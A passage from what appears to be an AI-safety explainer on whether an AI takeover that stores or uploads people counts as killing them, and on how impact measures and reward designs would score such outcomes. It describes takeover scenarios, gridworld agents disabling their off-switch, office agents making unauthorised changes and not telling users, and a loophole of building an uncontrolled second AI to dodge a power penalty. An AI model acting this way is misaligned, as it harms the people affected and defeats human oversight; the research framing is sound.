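Turchin gives the longest list of reasons, in a letter meant to persuade an unfriendly AI that exterminating humanity isn't in its interest. He estimates that this letter, or a better one like it, has about a 1% chance of making a dangerous AI safer. The table sorts his main reasons and those already discussed by whether an AI that accepted them would need living people.

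| Reason for an AI to keep people | Does it need them alive? |
|---|---|
| Mass killing would provoke resistance and might get the AI shut down | Yes, until people can no longer threaten it |
| Early on, people could work in factories and their brains could do useful computing | Yes, until machines do both better |
| The AI may be in a simulation that tests how it treats people | Yes, if the testers count killing and scanning as a failure |
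| It cares a little about what people want | Yes, for everyone who wants to stay alive |
| Running simulations of human history could help it to predict what alien AIs are like | No |
| Each person holds information that nobody could reconstruct later | No |
| It may find some new use for people | No, if it can still revive them |
| It is curious about history | No |
| It may be able to sell people, or information about them | That depends on the buyer |

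The risk of resistance and the need for labour are good reasons for an AI to keep people alive, but both disappear as the AI gets stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares make the point about labour in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page of their online companion. In chess, a human working with an AI now plays worse than the AI does alone. They expect human help to make the results worse in almost every other job too, and an AI that wanted varied advice could design more varied minds than ours.

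The simulation argument could last longer, since an AI might never be sure that nobody was watching. But the argument depends on what the watchers want, which the AI can only guess.

Several of Turchin's other reasons are about keeping options open. An AI that waits can still kill people later, but it can't undo killing everyone. This is a reasonable argument against total loss, but it is much weaker once the AI has good scans and can use them. Turchin seems to accept this. In a passage headed "Kill us in a reversible way", he asks an AI that has to kill people to freeze or scan their brains first, to do it painlessly, and to leave it as late as possible. *epistle to the successor*, another open letter to a future AI, asks it to spare the biosphere or at least to keep the ability to restore it. It also offers a practical reason to spare us, since resurrected people would be much less inclined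 to trust whoever had eliminated them.

### Consent when the alternative is death

By Greenblatt's definition, an AI that uploads everybody might have killed everyone or no one, depending on whether they accept it. A commenter on his notes describes an awkward case for this definition, in which an AI manoeuvres people into choosing between dying, living on at some limited standard, and becoming uploads with a standard of living perhaps a thousand times higher. Most people would choose to be uploads if they thought about it carefully. The commenter calls this ambiguous consent at best, because the AI created the situation that forced the choice.

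One way to remove the pressure is to ask whether someone would still choose uploading if the AI had left Earth alone. People already eager to become emulations would pass this test, but many others wouldn't, including most of those who think the emulation would be somebody else. Another commenter suspects that many religious people would prefer an ordinary death to being uploaded and traded to aliens. Under this test, an AI that ruined the planet and then offered everyone a scan would have killed most of the people who said yes.

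Acceptance on reflection is a weaker requirement than consent, because people can come to accept something they would have refused beforehand. An AI might upload a woman against her will because it correctly predicts that she will be glad after thinking about it for a month. Greenblatt is tempted to say that she hasn't died, but he calls the question a mess. It also matters who does the reflecting. If the emulation is a different person, as biological views of identity imply, its gratitude can't show that the woman would have agreed, and she can no longer be asked. If nobody runs the scan, no reflection takes place and the AI can rely only on its prediction.

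Greenblatt doesn't think much depends on the answer, because he expects an AI that cares about people's wishes to leave them in their bodies. He considers "don't upload people without their consent when they consider this to be death" a natural rule for such an AI, and one that would take few resources to follow. His critic thinks this is very specific behavior to expect, even from an AI that is somewhat nice. How much the definition of death matters therefore depends on what an AI would do. If AIs would nearly always leave people alive or wipe them out completely, the definition would hardly change anyone's estimate.

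### The same forecast with three death tolls

If AIs would often stop at scanning, the definition could change the estimate a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that two people agree completely about what a takeover would lead to:

- 40%: the living outcome.
- 20%: the emulation outcome, with everyone accepting it on reflection.
- 15%: the storage-only outcome, with scans good enough to run.
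- 25%: total loss.

People with the same beliefs about AI can give different chances that everyone dies, depending on what they count as death. The chance is 60% if destruction of the body counts as death. It is 40% by Greenblatt's definition, which doesn't count the accepted uploads as deaths, and 25% if only information-theoretic death counts.

Soares agrees that an AI might well save our brain states and sell them to aliens, but he still calls it death when "the bodies of you and all your loved ones" go up in flames. He sees no need to add a caveat about exotic afterlives. He points out that most people say they believe in some afterlife, yet they warn their friends about lethal dangers without mentioning it. One commenter on the same post disagrees and doesn't count it as killing if an AI freezes everyone's brains and revives people later.

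Soares's usage is closer to how most people talk, and it makes clear what has happened to the bodies. But it doesn't help with the other disagreement. Greenblatt's main claim is that many people would go on living in the ordinary sense, and no definition can make that true or false. In the later comment, he put the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something similarly bad to them, at about 35%, up from 25%. He added that much of the change in his views came from uncertainty about what counts as extinction, so his own figures partly mix the two questions.

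Greenblatt and Soares agree that a takeover would be a disaster either way, because people would lose control of nearly everything beyond Earth and probably of Earth too. Greenblatt doesn't think anyone's plans should depend much on whether 25% or 90% of people would die. A commenter on Soares's post objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the distant galaxies. For them, a future in which their children grow up on Earth under an AI's control is very different from one in which their children are files in a memory bank, and a warning that everyone will die should mean that the first future can be ruled out.

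## Would an impact measure treat storing people as a reversible change?

An engineer who wanted to prevent the ending with Consensus-1 might try a simple rule that reduces the AI's reward whenever it makes a change that would be hard to undo. AI safety researchers have developed several precise versions of this rule, called impact measures. The best-known ones would penalize an AI much more for destroying everyone without a trace than for killing everyone and keeping good scans, even if it never ran the scans.

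### Why penalise change?

Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room with a vase in its way. If it is rewarded only for moving the box quickly, it has no reason to go around the vase. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they would also need penalties for scratching the floor, frightening the cat and everything else they would mind. An impact measure replaces this list with a general penalty for changing the world.

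*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) explains the hope behind building powerful AI that avoids large changes. A catastrophe is a very large change, so such an AI wouldn't cause one. Avoiding large changes might also be easier to specify than the full range of human values.

In the version by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent's total reward at each step is

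task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state).

The deviation measure, d, measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and β sets how much that matters compared with the task. Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind chose a penalty over an outright ban because some tasks require irreversible actions. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so the reward for the omelette has to be able to outweigh the penalty for breaking them.

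### Choosing a baseline

One possible baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. This baseline causes problems when the world changes by itself. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer, and agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt to keep it from being eaten. People age and die even if an AI does nothing, so an agent with this baseline could have a reason to store everyone before that happens.

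Another baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The agent is then not penalized for natural deaths, but it may try to cancel the results of its own work. In a second test world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase before it falls off the end of a conveyor belt and breaks. With some deviation measures, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. *Low impact* describes an AI that cures cancer and then keeps the world's annual death statistics constant. Similarly, an AI rewarded for reviving Marta, whom nobody else was going to revive, might wake her and then return her to storage.

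The stepwise baseline avoids this. At each step, the agent compares its action with doing nothing at that step only, so it has no reason to undo what it did earlier.

Doing nothing isn't always safe, though. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an AI driving on a highway, which would probably crash if it did nothing. An AI that runs an archive's cooling system is in a similar position. If everyone in storage would thaw as soon as the AI stopped working, the baseline already includes their loss, so the impact measure wouldn't penalize the AI for deliberately destroying them.

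### Three ways to measure deviation

A simple deviation measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But an agent that has done one irreversible thing then pays the maximum, so it pays no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to fix this. It starts from the reachability of one state from another:

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

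Here x is the state the agent is in and y is the state it might want to reach. π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and N is the number of steps that policy takes to get from x to y. E is the average over chance events. The discount γ is usually a little below 1, so the reachability R is lower for states that take longer to reach. R is 1 for the state the agent is already in and 0 for a state it can never reach.

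Relative reachability is then

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, S is the set of all states and |S| is how many there are. The sum runs over every state x in S. In words, it is the average, over all states, of how much less reachable each one is now than it would be from the baseline. Because of the "max", a state that has become easier to reach doesn't make up for one that has become harder.

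Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. In Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, — the agent keeps a set of auxiliary goals that it isn't trying to achieve, and pays a penalty when an action changes how well it could achieve them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect under goal i if it took action a in state s. The agent's reward for the action is its task reward minus λ × penalty ÷ scale, where λ sets how cautious the agent is. The scale is usually the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals after doing nothing. The auxiliary goals can be chosen at random, because actions that ruin many goals will probably ruin the ones people care about too.

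The vertical bars mean that the agent is also penalized for becoming more able. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent that hides from the people trying to switch it off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost.

The future tasks method offers a bonus for staying able to do whatever someone might ask for next. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, each possible task is to reach a particular state, and the bonus is

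β × D × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ,

where F(i) is the probability of task i, and D is 1 in a final state and 1 − γ before that. When chance plays no part, Vᵢ is γ raised to the larger of two numbers: the steps needed to complete the task from the current state, and the steps needed from the baseline. This method uses the baseline in which the agent has never acted. In worlds without chance, it gives an agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

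### A world with three states

None of these papers discusses archives, but a very small invented world shows how the formulas would apply. In state L, people are living. In state A, everyone is in the archive and nobody is living. In state G, nothing is left. The agent can get from L to A, from L to G or from A to G in one step. Revival, from A back to L, takes ten steps, and there is no way out of G. With a discount of 0.99, the reachabilities are:

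| State to reach | From L | From A | From G |
|---|---|---|---|
| L (people living) | 1 | 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 | 0 |
| A (people archived) | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| G (nothing left) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |

If the baseline is L, the penalties are

for A: (0.096 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.032

for G: (1 + 0.99 + 0) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.663

The agent's penalty for destroying everyone is about 21 times its penalty for storing them. The future tasks method gives the same gaps. Without β and D, the bonus is 0.993 in L, 0.961 in A and 0.330 in G, so storage lowers it by 0.032 and destruction by 0.663.

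If revival is impossible, the reachability of L from A falls to 0, and the penalty for A rises to 1 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.333. That is only half the penalty for G, although nobody will ever live again in either case. The difference comes entirely from counting the archive as a state worth keeping reachable.

### Able to revive people, but not going to

R is the best result the agent could get with any policy, including policies it will never follow. An AI that stores everyone therefore gets the same penalty of 0.032 whether it plans to revive them next week or never. The formula depends on whether revival is possible, while q, the chance that anyone revives a stored person, also depends on whether someone chooses to do it.

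A more capable AI would also receive a smaller penalty for the same act. If revival took 100 steps, the penalty for storage would be 0.211. If the AI found a way to revive people in ten steps, the penalty would fall to 0.032. With no discounting (γ = 1), an AI that was sure it could revive people eventually would receive no penalty for storing them.

Whether a change counts as reversible under an impact measure can depend on the level of skill assumed. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to recognise which states tend to come later than others, so that an agent could be penalised for moves that are hard to reverse. A network trained by watching an expert in kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery, might learn that broken vases naturally become whole. To avoid this, they trained the network on an agent acting at random.

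An agent acting at random would almost never revive anyone, so storing people should count as very hard to reverse on this approach. That seems closer to the truth, but the approach also makes ordinary skilled work look irreversible. For example, a surgeon's patient under anaesthetic wouldn't recover if everyone in the operating theatre began acting at random.

### Paying once for centuries in storage

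With the stepwise baseline, the agent in the three-state world receives a penalty of 0.032 when it stores people. At the next step, doing nothing would leave them in storage, so storage has become the baseline and the penalty is 0. The total penalty is the same whether people stay there for ten steps or ten thousand. Krakovna and colleagues intended this, because an agent penalized only once for each change has no reason to reverse it. But 8 billion stored people miss 8 billion years of life each year, at least until they would have died anyway.

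The agent may even have a reason not to revive them. If the measure penalizes every change in reachability, including increases, the penalty for storing people is (0.096 + 0.01) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.035. The penalty for reviving them from a baseline of A is the same, because the same reachabilities change in the opposite direction.

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which an agent opens the door of a house to go to the shop, and wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. With the stepwise baseline, even an agent that looks ahead is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty. They therefore recommend comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted. That comparison would also give an AI that had stored people a reason to revive them.

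But under that baseline, the AI would again wake Marta and then return her to storage. Lindner and colleagues distinguish undoing something the agent did on the way to its goal, such as opening a door, from undoing the goal itself. They conclude that no existing baseline encourages only the desirable kind of undoing.

### It depends on how someone lists the states

The three-state world has one state for people living and one for the archive, but a designer could use several states for either. The next table assumes that revival is impossible and that the agent can move between any two states in the same group in one step.

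| List of states | Penalty for storing everyone | Penalty for destroying everything | Storage as a share of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People living, people archived, nothing left | 0.333 | 0.663 | 50% |
| People living, nobody living | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 98 ways for people to live, one archive, nothing left | 0.970 | 0.980 | 99% |
| People living, 98 ways to arrange the archive, nothing left | 0.010 | 0.980 | 1% |

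The same two events happen in every row, but storage looks almost harmless when the designer describes the discs in great detail and the people hardly at all.

Whoever writes the list of states can also take a side in the dispute about personal identity without anyone noticing. If people living and copies of those people living count as a single state, a working emulation takes the world back to L. Someone who thinks the copies are new people would list two separate states. If the agent can still revive people as copies in ten steps, the penalty for storage then rises from 0.032 to 0.25, because the agent can never get the original people back.

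Naiff and Goel retell an extreme case in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly shifted the Earth's mass and will noticeably alter the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing every human is a tiny physical change compared with moving that much mass. Most people care far more about the humans, so a useful measure must include some judgement about what matters.

### Does attainable utility do better?

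With random goals, it hardly does. Suppose that each goal pays a random amount between 0 and 1 for every step the world spends in L, and likewise for A and G. If values are scaled so that earning 1 at every step for ever is worth 1, the average changes in what the agent could achieve are:

| | Storage, revival in ten steps | Storage, no revival | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | 0.032 | 0.333 | 0.663 |
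| Attainable utility, random goals | 0.014 | 0.086 | 0.250 |

The penalty for destruction is about 18 times the penalty for storage when revival is possible, compared with 21 times under relative reachability. When revival is impossible, the penalty for storage is only about a third of the penalty for destruction.

This calculation leaves out what should be the main advantage of attainable utility. Living people can switch an AI off, compete with it for land and vote against its power stations, so storing them would make many of its possible goals easier. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI could reach 50% of the best possible result on a goal of building solar panels while people are around, and 90% once they are in storage. On another goal, putting on plays with human actors, its achievable result drops from 80% to 72% because it would first have to take the actors out of storage.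 If the AI is penalized only for decreases, its average penalty across the two goals is 8 ÷ 2 = 4 points. If it is penalized for increases as well, the average is (40 + 8) ÷ 2 = 24 points.

So attainable utility can make the penalty for storing people six times as large, but only while people can get in the AI's way. Once the AI is too powerful for anyone to hinder, it can reach 90% on solar panels with or without them, so the penalty drops back to 4 points when people most need the protection. The stepwise baseline also gives a 24-point penalty for reviving stored people if they could interfere again after waking up.

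Naiff and Goel describe a way around the penalty for gaining power. An agent could build a second AI that it doesn't control, and that AI could gain power without triggering the penalty, because only the first agent's abilities count. This trick doesn't avoid a penalty for losing abilities, so it is a bigger problem for attainable utility than for relative reachability.

### What the early experiments found

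Researchers tested these measures mainly in gridworlds, which are small boards of squares where an agent moves up, down, left or right. In the 2018 tests, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility with the stepwise baseline left the sushi alone, kept the rescued vase safe, and avoided pushing a box into a corner from which it couldn't be moved. Agents using the simpler measure of how hard it is to get back to the baseline failed the box test with every baseline.

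Agents using attainable utility passed all five of Turner and colleagues' gridworld tests. Agents using relative reachability, with a baseline in which the agent never acts, failed two. They put the vase back on the belt in one and disabled their off-switch in the other. In a third gridworld, an agent that bumps into a pacing human removes the human from the board. An ordinary agent took the direct route and hit the human, while agents with either measure went around. That is encouraging, but the removal was irreversible. Testing how the measures treat archiving people would require a harder gridworld, in which the agent could put the human in a cupboard and later let them out.

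The future tasks method avoided every side effect on the boards where the researchers could calculate it exactly. On the largest board, they had to estimate it with a neural network, and the agent still caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an ordinary agent. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility in larger random worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. With only one random auxiliary goal, the agent finished its task and avoided many side effects.

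### Agents that send emails and delete files

Most agents today run on language models, and nobody can list every possible state of an inbox, let alone of the world. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces the concern with irreversible actions from relative reachability to newer safeguards, including one that blocks tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the attainable utility penalty more directly. They replace its auxiliary goals with a group of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple checks. Each overseer scores the agent's proposed action and a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing, and the total difference becomes the agent's penalty. The system becomes more cautious after each bad outcome and relaxes after good ones, which keeps the long-run rate of bad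 outcomes below a chosen target. In coding tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was deliberately misaligned. The method suits mistakes that people can survive and count, but a low average rate of bad outcomes gives little protection if the first one puts everyone in storage.

Other researchers have measured how often agents cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent changed something the user hadn't authorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings instead of one. Among runs that met the user's goal, the share was 12.8%, though it was only 4.1% on tasks with a clear request. Across all tasks, the rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The strongest models have changed since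 then, but these results show that finishing the task and leaving everything else alone are separate skills. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls completing a task while causing unintended damage "harmful success", and warns that the success may stop users from noticing the damage.

The benchmark of office tasks compares the agent's changes with a list of changes the user authorised, rather than using a baseline or reachability. Any other change counts as damage, even if it could easily be reversed. Nobody would have authorised Consensus-1 to store humanity, so doing so would count as damage however good the scans were. The drawback is that someone has to write the list, which is harder for actions that affect the whole world than for changes to a calendar.

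Two November 2026 papers suggest why it matters whether an agent regards an action as reversible. In tests for *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, researchers replaced an irreversible action with a reversible one for 13 agents. Four agents then acted more often in one set of tasks, by 21 to 44 percentage points, and three did so in another, by 29 to 38 points. In a third set, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about it in at most half of the runs in which they acted. *The Memory Trap* reports that memories of a harmless job, such as tidying files, can affect whether an agent asks or checks before an irreversible action in an unrelated job, such as changing a payment. If a future AI behaved like some of the agents in the first paper, believing that storage is reversible could make it more likely to store people and less likely to mention it.

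### Possible repairs

One repair is to give some states more weight than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggested this in 2018, with weights that an agent could learn from human feedback. Suppose L gets a weight of 0.98, and A and G get 0.01 each. If revival is impossible, the penalty is now 0.980 for storage and 0.990 for destruction, so archiving people barely reduces it. But if revival is possible in ten steps, the penalty for storage is only 0.98 × 0.096 ≈ 0.094, less than a tenth of the penalty for destruction, even if nobody is ever revived.

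A separate impact measure might still be useful even if its weights have to come from people and it seems simpler to teach the AI all of their values instead. In an interview for AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Krakovna said she wasn't very certain about this, but that a separate low-impact term might make the learned reward easier to interpret. An engineer might then be able to look up the weight on the archive and see whether it was too high.

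A second fix is to penalize the agent for time spent away from the baseline. The penalty has to depend on the state people are in now, not on the states the agent could put them in. Repeating the old penalty at every step isn't enough, because the ratio between the penalties for storing people and destroying them would stay the same. Instead, the agent might, for instance, get a penalty of 1 for every step on which nobody is living but people would have been if it had never acted. If it stored everyone and never restored them, its total penalty after 1,000 steps would be 1,000, the same as for destroying everyone.

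If this penalty counts each person separately, it also matches what each of them loses, which is two weeks for the dying patient and 40 years for Marta. Counting people separately also stops an AI from avoiding the penalty by leaving one person awake. But the penalty gives an AI that stored people long ago a strong reason to reverse the storage quickly, and Naiff and Goel warn that undoing old changes can harm people who have come to rely on those changes. The penalty also does nothing for people who are awake and miserable, which is a reason to consider rewarding welfare directly.

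The third repair is to measure what people themselves can still do. Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent can do, and an AI with a perfect archive may be able to do almost anything it could before, even though the people in the archive can't do anything. In the three-state world, people in L could stay there, store themselves or destroy everything. People in A can't leave it unless someone else revives them. If the AI never revives them, their loss of reachability is (1 + 0 + 0.99) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.663, the same as in G. If it revives them after ten steps, the loss is about 0.063.

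The repairs compare like this:

| What the agent pays for | Stored, never revived | Stored, revived after ten steps | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reachability for the agent | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.663 |
| The same, with most of the weight on people living | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.990 |
| Time with nobody living, over 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Lost reachability for people | 0.663 | 0.063 | 0.663 |

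In the first three columns of figures, only the last two rows distinguish an AI that wakes people from one that could but doesn't, and only those rows rate permanent storage as bad as destruction.

Measuring people's abilities is harder than this example suggests. A common measure is empowerment, which is roughly how much someone's actions can affect what happens next. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates it for AI agents from text records of what they did, but people's lives are much less well documented. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that empowerment can stay the same when one option replaces another. For example, if an AI took away someone's chance to see her daughter but gave her more films to choose from, her empowerment might not change.

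The measure also relies on a forecast of what the AI will do later. An AI could store everyone while planning to revive them, incur a penalty of 0.063, and then decide to use the electricity for something else. A penalty for the time people spend in storage doesn't have this weakness, because it keeps growing until they are awake.

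## What should an AI be rewarded for protecting?

An impact measure discourages an AI from changing the world, but it gives the AI no reason to help people who are awake and miserable. Designers could instead decide what they want to protect and reward the AI for it directly. Four candidates are:

- the number of people whose information someone could retrieve
- the number of people alive
- total welfare over time
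- total welfare over time, with a rule against ending or uploading anyone without their consent

The table shows how the six outcomes score on these objectives. It assumes that the AI brings about each outcome without asking anyone, that the population is 8 billion whenever anyone is alive, and that every life is equally good. Revival (in repaired bodies) or rebuilding happens after 1,000 years. The two headcounts, in billions, are for 10,000 years from now. Welfare is the total up to then, in trillions of good years of life.

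| Outcome | Today's people who are retrievable | People alive | Total welfare | Welfare with the consent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living | 8 | 8 | 80 | 80 |
| Emulation | 8 | 8 if emulations count, otherwise 0 | 80 | Forbidden |
| Delayed revival | 8 | 8 | 72 | Forbidden |
| Rebuilt population | 8 | 8 | 72 | Forbidden |
| Storage-only | 8 | 0 | 0 | Forbidden |
| Total loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | Forbidden |

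If an AI is rewarded for the number of people who can be retrieved, five of the six outcomes tie for the top score. The AI might even prefer to keep people in storage, because living people forget things and die in accidents, while a sealed vault loses much less information.

An AI rewarded for the number of people alive would get nothing for only storing information about them, but it could earn the full reward by keeping 8 billion people sedated in bed. The designers would also have to decide whether an emulation counts as a living person, which is the same dispute as the one about w.

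An AI could raise total welfare by replacing people. Suppose it killed everyone and spent 20 years raising a new population that was 10% happier. The gap would eliminate 160 billion good years of life, but over 10,000 years the extra happiness would add the equivalent of about 8 trillion. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) describes a more extreme possibility, in which some digital minds might be "super-beneficiaries" with much stronger interests than people have. An AI that only added up welfare would give all the resources to them.

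The consent rule forbids the massacre. It only restricts what the AI does, so if an asteroid had killed everyone, the AI could still earn 72 for rebuilding the population. But the rule would also allow the AI to let human birth rates fall to zero and give the space to happier minds, without killing or uploading anyone.

The rule also depends on measuring welfare and consent. Nobody can measure welfare directly, so the designers would have to score the AI on something like people's own reports, which it might learn to influence. Bostrom and Shulman warn that somebody could engineer consent too, and that powerful AIs might find people easy to persuade. As one safeguard for digital minds, they suggest letting an earlier saved version see the effects of a change and veto it, which would be a good use for an archive.

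### Stock and flow

A stock is an amount that exists at a moment, like the water in a bath, while a flow happens over a period, like the water running from the tap. The contents of an archive are a stock, and so is the number of people alive on a given day. Living is a flow, because activities such as reading a book or raising a daughter take time.

A reward that depends only on a final state can miss the life people live before then. For example, an AI might be rewarded on 1 January 2100 according to how many people are alive and well that day. It could store everyone in 2030, wake them on 31 December 2099 and get the full reward, even though people would otherwise have lived a combined 560 billion years in that time. They may have lost little if they can still live all the years they had left when they were stored. But the reward gives the AI no reason to keep them awake after 1 January.

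Rewarding the AI at each moment for how people are doing would capture the flow, but an agent that keeps earning reward has a reason to avoid being switched off. Lindner and colleagues raise this problem about a related proposal, which keeps rewarding an agent in every state where its task is complete. They also point out that some tasks have no finishing point and build up reward as they go. Looking after people seems to be such a task, so designers may have to accept some of this risk and control it in another way.

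### Rewarding an agent for other people's prospects

A final-state reward can take account of later lives if it depends on what people can expect from then on. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed a reward of this kind. When their agent reaches its final state, it receives

α₁ × its own task reward + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(final state).

Each V is a possible estimate of how much reward others will collect after the agent has finished, and P(V) is the probability that the estimate is right. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent values its own reward and others' reward, respectively, and γ is the usual discount on later rewards. Before the final state, the agent gets only its own task reward.

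One experiment tested the idea in a gridworld where agents build boxes in a factory that has only one key. When two agents worked at the same time, a selfish agent left with the key. An agent with a caring coefficient of just over 0.01 put the key back on its way out. It lost one point by doing so, and the other agent avoided losing 90.

If Marta is in storage, her expected reward depends on what others will actually do. A revival that is possible but will never happen earns no credit, which is an improvement on reachability penalties. Her V would be roughly w × q × the value of the revived life, and zero if nobody is going to revive her. However, the designers have to include her among the people whose prospects count, because estimating V only from people outside storage would leave her out.

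Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe two variants that would treat an archive quite differently. One uses only the lowest V. If all lives are worth living and one person is in permanent storage, the lowest V is already zero, so storing the other 8 billion wouldn't reduce the agent's reward any further. The other variant gives no credit for raising anyone's prospects above where they started. This keeps the agent from replacing people with happier ones, because the newcomers' happiness can't make up for Marta's loss.

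None of these rewards depends on what happens to others before the agent finishes. An AI could store everyone while it worked and wake them at the end without penalty. It could also put off the penalty for leaving them in storage by never finishing, an incentive that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge. Their version for agents that act at the same time gives a reward at every step, so it would count the years people spend in storage.

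### Rewarding an agent for people's power

A stored person can't choose anything, so another approach is to reward an AI for how much people can choose. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) developed an objective of this kind, which adds up human power over time. The AI doesn't need to know what anyone wants. In all five training runs in a small gridworld, their robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of the way of a person whose goal it didn't know.

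Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version from a list of axioms. In both versions, a person's power depends on an effective number of goals,

X = Σ C²,

where C is roughly the probability that the person would attain a particular goal if they wanted it. The 2026 version discounts C for delay. Squaring is the suggested setting, and it favours reliable options over long shots. Someone who can choose freely between eight goals has an X of 8, which is 3 bits of power because 2³ = 8. Someone who can't affect a fixed outcome has an X of 1, or 0 bits.

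Sleep hardly changes X, because the sleeper will soon be able to act again, but storage can reduce it greatly. Suppose Marta could attain any of 1,000 goals almost at once, and the AI discounts by 1% a year. If she goes into storage and is certain to wake in 400 years, the C for each goal falls to 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018. The condition she is already in adds 1, so her X is 1 + 1,000 × 0.018² ≈ 1.3. With a 25% chance of revival, her X is about 1.02. If the AI models the woman who wakes as somebody else, it is exactly 1.

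The objective gives extra protection to people with little power. In the simplest setting, each person adds 1 divided by the number of options they have to a sum that the AI tries to keep small. If Marta and Ines are both alive with two options each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. Putting Marta in permanent storage leaves her with one option, which raises her contribution to 1, and the total then stays above 1 however many options Ines gains. Heitzig and Potham describe this as a reason not to take away a person's last binary choice.

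The protection weakens as the number of people grows. For three people with two options each, the sum is 1.5, and storing one of them lowers it if each of the other two ends up with more than four options. Heitzig and Potham include a setting, ξ, that strengthens the protection. By their formula, ξ would have to be about 33 instead of 1 to protect one person's last choice against any gain to 8 billion others who also start with two options.

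A worse problem appears if the AI stops counting stored people as people. In the example with Marta and Ines, removing Marta from the sum leaves only Ines's ½, which is a better score than leaving both women alone. Someone who doesn't exist adds nothing to the sum, just like someone with unlimited power, so every birth makes the score worse. Both papers leave open who counts as human and how to handle changes in population. A designer could fix part of this by keeping everyone now alive on the list permanently, with an X of 1 after death or in permanent storage, so that storing Marta would score as badly as killing her.

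It also matters whose power the AI counts. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that shares a gridworld with a user it helps and a bystander it doesn't. In one set of tests, the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. The bystander lost influence in 96% of the layouts when the assistant acted on a guess about the user's goal, and in 27% when it tried to increase the user's power. This is probably because the goal-guessing assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. An AI might store people because it treats their actions the same way.

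Yang and colleagues also point out that a state can stay reachable through others' actions, even when a person's own actions no longer affect whether it happens. A machine might wake Marta and take her to Paris, so Paris is still a possible future for her, but she has no say in it. Measures of influence detect that loss, which measures of reachability can miss. When the team rewarded the assistant for the user's and the bystander's power together, the bystander gained in 52% of the layouts where the user-only assistant had done harm. In the rest there was no significant change, and the user earned less.

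Language models can learn a little of this too. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. The 18 participants in a study preferred it to a standard assistant 78% of the time. However, this task is much narrower than looking after a population.

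Power also differs from welfare, since a lonely person may have thousands of options and a contented baby has very few. An AI rewarded only for people's power would protect them from storage fairly well, but might do little about misery that left their options intact.

### Does a designer have to settle w first?

A designer can arguably choose the right reward without settling the value of w, which philosophers still dispute. If people stay alive, they keep their bodies, brains and memories, so they survive on both psychological and biological views. Their projects carry on and humanity continues without a break. The archive survives too, which satisfies even someone who values the information for its own sake. An archive alone preserves only what some of these views value. If the designer settles for scans and w is 0, everyone is dead, whereas protecting the living loses little even if w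 is 1.

Bostrom and Shulman think an emulation can count as survival, but they make a similar argument about sharing resources between humans and super-beneficiaries. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest. On the total view, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving everything to super-beneficiaries. From an ordinary human perspective, it may be over 90% as good as giving everything to humans, because digital minds could create so much wealth. They recommend making the split more likely, partly as a hedge against moral error.

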